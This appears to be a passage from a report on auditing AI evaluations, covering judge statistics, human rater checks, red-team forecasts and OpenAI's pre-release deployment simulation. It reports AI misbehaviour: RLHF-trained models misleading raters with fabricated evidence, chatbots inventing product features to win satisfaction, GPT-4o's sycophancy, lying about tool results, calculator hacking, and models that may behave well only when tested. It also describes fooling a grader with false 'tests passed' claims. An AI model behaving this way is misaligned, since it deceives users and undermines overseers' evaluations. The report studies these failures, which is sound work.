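If they disagree on 15% of the faulty changes, the company needs about 460. The saving would be smaller if they disagreed more often.

Running each grader several times on every case can also help if its verdicts vary from run to run. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling each question ten times instead of once reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Repeats remove only the randomness in a model's answers, so they would help little with a grader that nearly always gives the same verdict on the same change.

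#### Combining cheap scores with trusted labels

A model can score every case for very little money, but its scores can't replace knowing which decisions were right. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that how often a system is right generally can't be determined from model judges' scores alone, even with unlimited scores from any number of judges. Right-or-wrong scores can still be used to rank systems if the judges make errors at the same rates for every system. With three or more score levels, even the ranking may be impossible to recover.

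Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of evidence. The company has a model score all the cases and has engineers label a random sample, then calculates:

estimate = average score on all cases + average of (label − score) on the labelled cases

The second term removes the model's bias, whatever its size. The estimate is more precise than one based on the labels alone if the scores predict the labels well. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb for a tuned version of the method. With many unlabelled cases, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between scores and labels, so a model with an R² of 0.5 roughly halves the number.

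*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) includes an example with an R² of 0.70, in which 65 human reviews and 2,000 model scores give the same precision as 200 human reviews. Adding more scores could save at most five more reviews, because the number of reviews can't fall below 30% of 200, or 60. Kim also calculates how many reviews can be saved by reviewing a larger share of the cases where the model is less reliable. When the R² was 0.8 for one type of case and 0.1 for another, this saved up to 12.9% of the reviews compared with sampling both types equally. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it saved barely 2%.

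Rare faults make the method much less useful. In the running example, using the grader's verdicts as the scores gives an R² of 0.14, so the company would save about 14% of its labels. Without tuning, it would need about 64% more labels than if it ignored the grader, according to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The tuned version avoids this by counting each block as 0.3 of a fault instead of a whole one.

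Chen, Guo and Li found the same problem in skin cancer images, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. Their best model was fairly good at picking out the cancers, but it reduced the number of labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. For two common types of pancreatic cell, where the R² was 0.98, the number fell from 785 to 306.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using a judge only if its R² with human labels is at least 0.4, and rejects any judge below 0.2, which would exclude the company's grader. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels for any calculation. The paper strongly warns against running statistical tests on raw judge scores. In its simulations, for many measures of agreement, false findings were most common when judges and humans agreed almost perfectly. This is probably because a very consistent judge's scores have so little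 noise that even a small bias can appear statistically significant.

### Planning with Causal Judge Evaluation

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) turn this approach into a procedure for planning an evaluation. They use a small labelled sample to fit a curve that converts a cheap judge's scores into trusted scores, apply the curve to every case, and correct the average with the labelled cases. They tested the method on 4,961 user prompts, each answered by five AI configurations. With 5% of the prompts labelled, it ranked 99% of pairs of configurations correctly and cost $4.05, compared with $55 for labelling everything.

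The saving depends on several conditions:

- All five configurations shared one set of labels. For a single configuration the saving was 8.8-fold, and with 25% of prompts labelled it was 3.5-fold.
- The 99% is the best case. Across all sample sizes and labelling rates, accuracy averaged 94%.
- The trusted scores came from GPT-5, at about 16 times the price of the cheap judge, so the test shows agreement with a stronger model and not with people or events.
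- The labelled cases have to resemble the rest. When Landesberg and Narayan changed the mix of labelled cases in a separate test, the estimates were off by as much as 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The curve has to hold for each configuration. It overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on the same scale.

To check the last condition, Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50–200 new labels for each configuration or time period. They also tested the method on programming problems, using unit tests to determine whether the code was correct. In that test, about 50 labels reduced the error by only 18% compared with raw judge scores, and the curve failed for a model judging its own code.

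For a new subject, they suggest starting with about 2,000 cases and labelling 25% of them. The company can use the results to calculate its minimum detectable effect for different numbers of cases and labels. If the number of labels is fixed, scoring more cases and labelling a smaller share of them works better.

If scores and labels both come out of one budget, the best share to label is:

labels / scores = √(cost of a score / cost of a label) × √(label variance / score variance)

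The two variances measure how much one label and one score each add to the uncertainty of the final estimate. In the prompt experiment, the cost ratio was 0.064 and the variance ratio was 0.45. Multiplying their square roots, 0.25 and 0.67, gives a best share of about 17%. The cheap 5% design therefore included too few labels to give the most precise estimate. If an engineer's review cost 1,000 times as much as a score and the variances stayed the same, the best share would be about 2%.

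### Cases for common audit questions

The figures below use 80% power at the 5% significance level for comparisons between two groups, and 95% confidence otherwise. Except where noted in the table, they assume independent cases, a single comparison and accurate outcomes.

| Audit question | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Is the fault rate among approved changes 3% or 5%? | 1,500 approved changes per group |
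| Is it 3% or 4%? | 5,300 per group |
| The same, with 20 changes per project and a correlation of 0.05 | 10,300 per group |
| The same as 3% or 4%, as one of 20 comparisons | 10,100 per group |
| The same as 3% or 4%, with 80% of faults surfacing and 1% false reports | 9,100 per group |
| What share of blocked changes were faulty, to within 5 points? | 340 randomly checked blocks, if the share is about a third |
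| Is a grader's catch rate 55% or 60%, using separate cases? | 1,530 faulty changes per grader |
| The same, with both graders judging the same cases | 460 faulty changes, if they disagree on 15% |
| Is a rare harm below 0.1%? | 3,000 outcomes without one |
| Is a rare harm below 0.01%? | 30,000 outcomes without one |
| Does a typical radiologist detect enough cancers? | 2,770 mammograms |
| Do a cheap judge's converted scores still hold for a new system? | 50–200 trusted labels |

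## Checking human raters

AI developers pay people to compare responses, score how helpful or harmful they are, and decide whether they break the developer's rules. Many of these judgments go into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer trains a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then trains the AI to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), developers now use synthetic data too, but human feedback still has a central role. A rater's mistake can affect more than the response being rated, because the AI learns to produce more of whatever the rater liked.

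An auditor can check a rater's label later by finding out whether the answer was true, whether the advice worked out for the person who took it, or whether experts with more time reverse the label. The experts should review a random sample of labels, because the reversal rate for disputed labels alone would overstate how often raters are wrong, just as the overturn rate for challenged pitches overstates how often umpires are wrong.

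### Raters who accept wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes raters easier to fool. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Readers without a time limit had already determined the right answers for the first task. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had about 34 tests on average.

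The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. They did not know which outputs came from before RLHF and which from after. Their approval rate rose by 6–14 percentage points after RLHF, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. They also accepted far more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
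| Reading questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because raters spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote. Its wrong arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. These miss rates alone can't show whether raters became worse at telling right from wrong or just more willing to approve.

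Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that much of the effect may come from bugs in the training setup. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning, which was too short to determine the answer in about 88% of cases, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly and learned to sound convincing instead. When the critics used full passages, a newer model and revised prompts, training raised accuracy to over 70%. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text.

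The critics reran only one of the three setups, without human raters. Their result doesn't undermine the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it makes the original experiment weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

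### Foresight and hindsight

A rater who scores an AI's advice right after a conversation has to predict how well it will work out. Liang, Hu and colleagues call this judging by foresight in *RLHS* (2025). The AI can improve its score by making the rater too optimistic, without giving better advice. A rater who judges by hindsight scores the advice after seeing what happened next.

Both judgments estimate the same thing, the average utility U over possible states of the world s:

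foresight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from a forecast that ignores the conversation

The conversation can still affect what the person does, but it can no longer affect the forecast of how that turns out. The AI therefore gains nothing by distorting the person's expectations, even if the forecast is inaccurate.

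Liang and colleagues also calculated how long a rater needs to wait. Suppose each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. Stopping after N steps then changes the comparison between two responses by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight and 0.05 with 50. The company with the model grader faces the same trade-off when it chooses its outcome window.

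#### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers on products, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose one of three options or none. The chatbot had access to every option's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer's utility was 0 if they chose nothing and −1 if they chose an option that failed the requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

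A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the feedback. It compared two chatbots either straight after the conversations or after being shown whether its purchase had met the requirement. The researchers call the second method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

In all three settings, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility. In one of the shopping experiments, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. When the small chatbot model also made the forecasts, utility was still 0.12.

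This experiment avoids the main flaw that Chandna and colleagues found in Wen's. The chatbot had all the information it needed to tell the truth, yet it learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked.

Showing raters the outcome is consistent with the earlier advice to hide it from reviewers, because those reviewers were judging the decision itself and the customers were judging how well the advice served them. In Liang's settings, an option either had the feature or didn't, so luck played no part. Where luck matters, a developer would need to average over many outcomes.

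#### The human study

The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways, in the shopping setting only. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
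| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An auditor who saw only the first ratings would have judged the two chatbots equal. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

The participants were not spending their own money, though, and they heard the outcome within minutes instead of living with it. They also faced only ten shopping scenarios, so their results are clustered and provide less evidence than results from 200 independent people would. The difference was large and consistently favoured simulated hindsight across the scenarios, so its direction is probably right for this kind of shopping.

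There is less reason to trust the simulated customer in general. Liang and colleagues compared its choice of chatbot with the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and the two matched every time. That result is still consistent with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%. The majority choice also doesn't show how much individual customers differ.

Simulated hindsight can also omit the part of the outcome that matters. One chatbot told a customer about a suitable $950 dishwasher but didn't mention a suitable one for $770. The customer learned only that the purchase met the requirement, so the feedback didn't reveal the omission.

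### What users report later

Real users' ratings can reverse in a similar way. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. In separate feedback data, such conversations received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. But The Decoder reports that ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's judgments or followed its scripts. One user wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

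People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept rating their conversations highly. A user's later satisfaction is therefore a poor test of advice that may have misled them, and an auditor also needs to check the facts. The known outcomes are also a selective sample, because the researchers could learn what users had done only if the users mentioned it to Claude.

Trials with planned follow-up avoid that problem. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations but didn't benefit their long-term wellbeing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. The study followed them for three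 weeks, recording what they did with the advice and how satisfied they were with their social lives. A developer could follow up a random sample of its own users in the same way. Many of them would have outcomes to report, since *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people said they had followed an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

### Severity and drift

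Exam boards have long known that a mark depends partly on the marker. Myford and Wolfe's two-part guide, *Detecting and Measuring Rater Effects Using Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2003–2004), covers several ways markers differ. Some mark the same work more severely than others, some give nearly everything a middling score, and some let one overall impression influence every separate score (the halo effect).

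*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual model for separating severity from quality:

log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = θ − δ − λ − τ

θ is the quality of the work, δ is the difficulty of the task, λ is the rater's severity and τ is how hard it is to move up to score k. Suppose an average rater, with a λ of 0, is equally likely to pass or fail a piece of work. A rater with a λ of 0.5 would pass it 38% of the time. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this model to people's ratings of summaries, and checks how far its predictions are from the actual scores.

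The model can estimate a rater's severity without outcome data, but only relative to the other raters. If polished wrong answers made every rater more lenient, as may have happened in Wen's experiment, the model would attribute the higher scores to better answers.

A rater's severity can also drift. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out blue dots from a series that ranged from blue to purple. As blue dots became rarer, people started to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. As an AI improves, raters might similarly start to flag milder problems, which would hide some of the improvement.

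The company could check its human reviewers for this. Suppose a reviewer, like the model grader, catches 55% of faulty changes and flags 7.1% of sound ones. If the share of faulty changes fell from 6% to 2%, the reviewer should flag about 8% of all changes instead of 10%. If the reviewer still flagged 10%, their threshold would probably have moved, unless the remaining faults were easier to spot.

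However, people don't always become stricter when problems are rare. Anthropic's testers saw very few dangerous commands, and they blocked a smaller share of those commands late in a session.

### Measured changes and a proposed one

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography workshop where 197 radiologists wrongly flagged 17% of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 28% in the late morning. The researchers also found nine people in an image-labelling dataset whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the two halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks. The researchers chose these nine because their accuracy had fallen, so the nine are weak evidence of how common such drift is. The paper's own method, which sends cases to an expert or a model according to the expert's recent accuracy, has been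 tried only on simulated experts.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material changes which responses raters prefer. If poor working conditions shifted most raters' preferences in the same direction, collecting more labels would not remove the bias, and the reward model would learn it. The paper offers five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but it does not measure the effect. It also acknowledges that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who compare ordinary responses.

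Inconsistent ratings are better documented. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 281 cases where one person had rated the harmfulness of two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of them, the ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. These cases came from just three pairs of prompts, so the figure could be quite different for other prompts.

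Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too permissive. But someone who scores nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the difference in scores. Removing any group of raters would also change some majorities by chance. No outcome in the data shows whether the consistent raters were right.

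### Auditing one pool of raters

Suppose the company hires ten people to label code changes as faulty or sound, and plans to train its next grader on their labels. It first needs all ten to judge some of the same changes, because otherwise it can't tell a strict rater from one who happened to get worse code.

A random sample of 400 changes would include only about 24 faulty ones, so the company picks 200 at random from those its grader blocked and 200 from those the grader approved. This gives about 72 faulty changes and 328 sound ones. Over a month, the company mixes them into each rater's normal work without marking them. Each rater sees them in a different order, so the company can also compare judgments made early and late in a session. In a larger pool, each change could go to two or three randomly chosen raters, provided that shared changes linked all the raters, directly or through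 other raters.

The company then waits 90 days for faults in the approved changes to surface. Experts review the blocked changes without seeing any rater's label or the grader's verdict, and one more expert settles disagreements. Three of the raters might score as follows:

| Rater | Changes flagged | Faults caught (of 72) | Sound changes flagged (of 328) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 | 43 | 26 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
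| B | 130 | 58 | 72 | 1.64 | −0.04 |
| C | 128 | 43 | 85 | 0.89 | 0.20 |

B and C flag almost the same number of changes, so the severity model would rate them about equally severe. Checks of the model's fit might show that C disagrees with the others about which changes are worst, but the adjudicated answers are needed to show that C is wrong. B is as good as A at recognising faults but flags changes on less evidence. The difference in d′ between B and C is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, though the company should allow for having compared ten people.

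B needs examples of where the company wants the line, and C needs training in recognising faults. Even without training, C would probably score somewhat better next month, because a very low score is usually partly bad luck. If several raters need training, the company can train a random half of them first and compare the two halves' scores on new changes.

Meanwhile, it can give each label the weight it deserves. A flag from B multiplies the odds of a fault by B's catch rate divided by B's false-alarm rate, or 3.7. A flag from C multiplies them by 2.3, and a pass from A by 0.44. The starting odds are 0.064, because 6% of changes are faulty. If B and C flag a change and A passes it:

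odds of a fault = 0.064 × 3.7 × 2.3 × 0.44 = 0.24

The change has a 19% chance of being faulty, although a majority vote would label it faulty. Reweighting can't correct mistakes that all the raters share, so the company should keep adjudicating a random sample of the changes on which they all agree.

### Labels that no outcome can test

Some labels express only a preference, so there may be no true answer to check them against. Many others also include a prediction, which auditors can test against later outcomes.

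| Label | What can test it later | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| This answer is correct | A reference answer, a test or the event itself | Little, if the reference is sound |
| This advice is helpful | Whether it met the user's goal, and whether the user regrets it | Whether the goal was a good one |
| This output is harmful | Whether the instructions work, and whether anyone was hurt | How much risk is acceptable |
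| This reply has the better tone | Nothing | Which tone is better |

For the untested parts, an auditor can still check whether raters have stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange more than once and given different scores. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them. One person, for example, scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the score seemed to depend on which consideration the rater had in mind. One rater scored an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

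Consistency doesn't make a preference correct, and two raters can consistently disagree because they understand "helpful" differently. The company could clarify its instructions and see whether the disagreement disappears. If the disagreement remains, the company has to decide whose preferences the AI should follow, and it shouldn't retrain the minority as though they had missed a fault.

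## Checking red-teamers and pre-release tests

A red team's list of the failures it caused is harder to audit than a rater's label, which concerns one response and can often be checked. Suppose a red-teamer gets a faulty change past the company's model grader by writing in the description that all the tests passed. The failure is real, but coding agents might cause it every day or never. An auditor also can't tell from the list what the red team missed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can lead to quantitative tests.

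Many red teams also report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts that worked. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this rate alone is poor evidence about a model, because some attacks work on nearly everything. Suppose an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. When a model withstands the campaign, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead broke 85% of safe models, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5. The company could estimate both rates by having its red team attack versions of the grader with and without a known weakness.

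### Turning a report into a forecast

The company can make a red team's findings checkable by turning them into forecasts before release. For each type of failure, the red team writes down how often it expects the failure to occur in normal use and how much harm the failure would do. It should describe the harm as an event that people can recognise later, because "high severity" is too vague to check. The team should also list what it didn't test.

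Suppose the company did this before switching on its grader, which went on to miss 270 faulty changes in its first month:

| Failure type | Predicted harm | Forecast misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description falsely claims that the tests passed | A bug that users notice | 120 | 110 |
| Fault in a configuration file | An outage of over an hour | 20 | 60 |
| Command that deletes customer data | Permanent loss of data | Fewer than 1 | 0 |
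| Fault in a change to more than ten files | Not tested | No forecast | 100 |

The first forecast was close, and the second was too low by a factor of three. The company can also check the predicted harm by counting how many of the 60 configuration faults caused an outage of over an hour. One month of approvals is too little to test the forecast about deleted data. The red-teamers don't deserve blame for the last 100 misses, because they had said they didn't test large changes. Whoever approved the release knew about that gap and can now see that it accounted for 37% of the misses.

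To compare forecasters, the company needs a score that rewards them for giving the rate they really expect. A common choice is the negative log-likelihood:

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]

p is the forecast rate, N is the number of cases and K is the number that failed. Lower scores are better. For configuration faults, N is 9,000 and K is 60. The red team's forecast of 20 scores 386, a forecast of 45 would have scored 363, and a perfect forecast of 60 would have scored 360. These numbers mean little on their own, so the company should also score a simple rival forecast, such as the previous grader's rate.

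A forecast can also cover failures that nobody has seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians developed for counting species, estimates the chance that the next session will show a new type of failure. It divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions tested, so if 10 types appeared exactly once in 5,000 sessions, the chance is about 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that a developer can check after every session, stopping when it is low enough. In a test on records of real coding sessions containing 538 types of failure, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new type was below 10%. The bound ignores severity, so a new way of deleting a database counts the same as a new way of misnaming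 a file.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether OpenAI could forecast how often a new model would misbehave. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model. Keep each conversation up to that message, which is called the prefix, and delete the rest.
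2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of known kinds.
4. Freeze a model grader for each kind, and use the share of replies that it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same frozen graders on the new model's real replies.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample left out business customers, OpenAI's coding product and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

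Real conversations have an important advantage over invented tests because models can often recognise the tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% each of real and simulated conversations. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would seem safer to a red team than it turned out to be.

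#### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test set OpenAI already used, which consists of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. They considered only categories of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

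This gap probably overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where the tests had found no unsafe replies from any of the models. Without extremism, the simulation would have been right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times. Also, nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

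The simulation also forecast the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error of these forecasts was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than a forecast that every rate would stay the same as in the previous release. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Those 11 included 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed a lot and only 3 of the other 9.

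The average score depends mostly on the most common kinds of misbehaviour, so it helps to recalculate it with one category left out at a time, as Birnbaum did with umpires. GPT-5.4 presented facts that its own reasoning indicated were false in 322 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation's forecast was 127, and the previous model's rate was 268. Without that category, the simulation would have had a better average score than the previous model's rates. The result is only weak evidence against the simulation, but a developer that already has a reliable rate from its last release shouldn't assume that simulating the next release will give a better forecast.

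#### Calculator hacking

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The "no change" forecast of 11.0 was also too low, but only by a factor of about three.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations. The simulated and real replies now followed the same user messages, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. They traced most of the largest errors to it. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, no category would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the kind ChatGPT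 uses, which they have since fixed.

The simulation was better at discovering calculator hacking than at measuring it. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that their automated search would have caught it before that release. It was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations, so the search succeeded in the one case available for testing. OpenAI describes the method as a complement to red-teaming, partly because it can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

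#### Coding agents and outside auditors

The company with the model grader would find its coding agents harder to simulate, because agents read files, run commands and use the network. Letting an untested agent do this on live systems could cause the harm the company wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model invent the tools' responses. They gave it the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. It wrongly picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

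Outside auditors can't see a developer's private conversations, but they can run a less accurate version of the simulation on public ones. When the researchers used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the simulation was right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better. Its predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data.

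### Late changes and shared graders

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit them, although they may have picked up impressions from six weeks of public use. OpenAI's announcement calls the forecasts "pre-registered" and doesn't mention the update.

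Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision whether to release GPT-5.4, and they did not significantly beat the "no change" forecast (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did beat Challenging Prompts, but that result weakened to p = 0.047 after the researchers fixed an error in how they had calculated the Challenging Prompts forecast. The researchers also corrected the previous model's rate of false facts from 74 to 268, which made their own method look worse. They disclosed both corrections and don't treat the remaining advantage as confirmed.

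The second problem is that the same graders produced both the forecasts and the observed rates. Suppose a model lies in 400 of every 100,000 replies and the grader recognises only half of the lies. The forecast and the observed rate could then both be 200 per 100,000, and the forecast would look perfect. Flagging honest replies as lies would also make two models look more alike, as false reports of faults do with two groups of agents.

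OpenAI had a good reason to keep the graders the same, since a new grader could have changed the measured rates even if the model's behaviour had stayed the same. But the study shows only that the simulation can predict what the graders will flag. To learn how often the models actually misbehave, people would have to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged replies.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

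OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, automated tests generally looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

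The trial with users was a poor check because it judged the updated model by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added to the training signals for that update. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people would do well in the trial too. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots similarly earned good ratings until customers found out what they had bought.

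The testers were right to have doubts, but one release can't show whether such doubts are reliable. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, including harmless ones, many of their warnings will be false alarms. OpenAI could check this by comparing what happened after each of the five major updates it had made to GPT-4o since May 2024 with the doubts testers had raised about it. These testers' doubts were also vague. Some were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, so the warning probably looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time.

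The record would be better if each tester wrote down what seems wrong and the chance that the company will have to withdraw the update within a month. This matters more now that OpenAI has committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when trials with users look good. When it blocks an update, nobody will learn whether that update would have caused trouble. OpenAI also plans to give some updates to volunteers first, which would provide at least some of the missing outcomes.

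### Scoring individual red-teamers

Serious incidents are too rare to show which red-teamers are good at their job, so an auditor can instead use a larger set of failures that includes minor ones. A failure should count as a red-teamer's miss only if it existed in the version they tested and they had the assignment, access and time to find it.

Suppose one red-teamer reported 9 failures that engineers managed to reproduce. Another 12 came to light in the year after release, but 5 of those involved features that the company added later or areas that it had assigned to someone else. That leaves 7 misses:

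catch rate = 9 / (9 + 7) = 56%

The 95% interval runs from about 33% to 77%, so the company can't use this figure to rank its red-teamers. It should also count reports that engineers couldn't reproduce or that turned out to be harmless, because a red-teamer can miss very little just by reporting everything.

The auditor has to allow for fixes the company made because of the red-teamer's reports. If engineers repaired 6 of the 9 failures before release, those 6 will never appear in the incident records. An auditor using only those records would count 3 catches and 7 misses, a catch rate of 30%. The company should keep a copy of the tested version so that engineers can confirm the failures on it.

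Fixes can also make a good forecast look wrong. A red-teamer who predicts 60 outages a month may persuade the company to remove the cause, and should not get a bad score when no outages follow. Red-teamers should therefore state whether each forecast assumes a fix. To test a forecast that assumes no fix, the company can run the old version of the grader on recorded changes without letting it approve anything.

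#### Estimating what two teams both missed

If two teams test the same version independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many failures both missed. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many in a second catch are marked. Researchers at Bell Labs first applied the method to software inspections, according to *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999).

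Suppose team A finds 24 failures in the company's grader and team B finds 20, including 12 that team A also found. Together they have found 32 different failures. Team B found half of team A's failures, so if it is equally good at finding the others, its 20 failures are half of the total. The total would then be 40, and both teams would have missed 8. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman corrects for bias in small samples:

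total = (24 + 1) × (20 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 = 39.4

This suggests that there are about 7 more failures that neither team found. The standard error is 4.6, so the number could plausibly be from 0 to 16. The overlap also provides a catch rate for each team before outcomes are known. Team A found 12 of team B's 20 failures, or 60%, and team B found 12 of team A's 24, or 50%.

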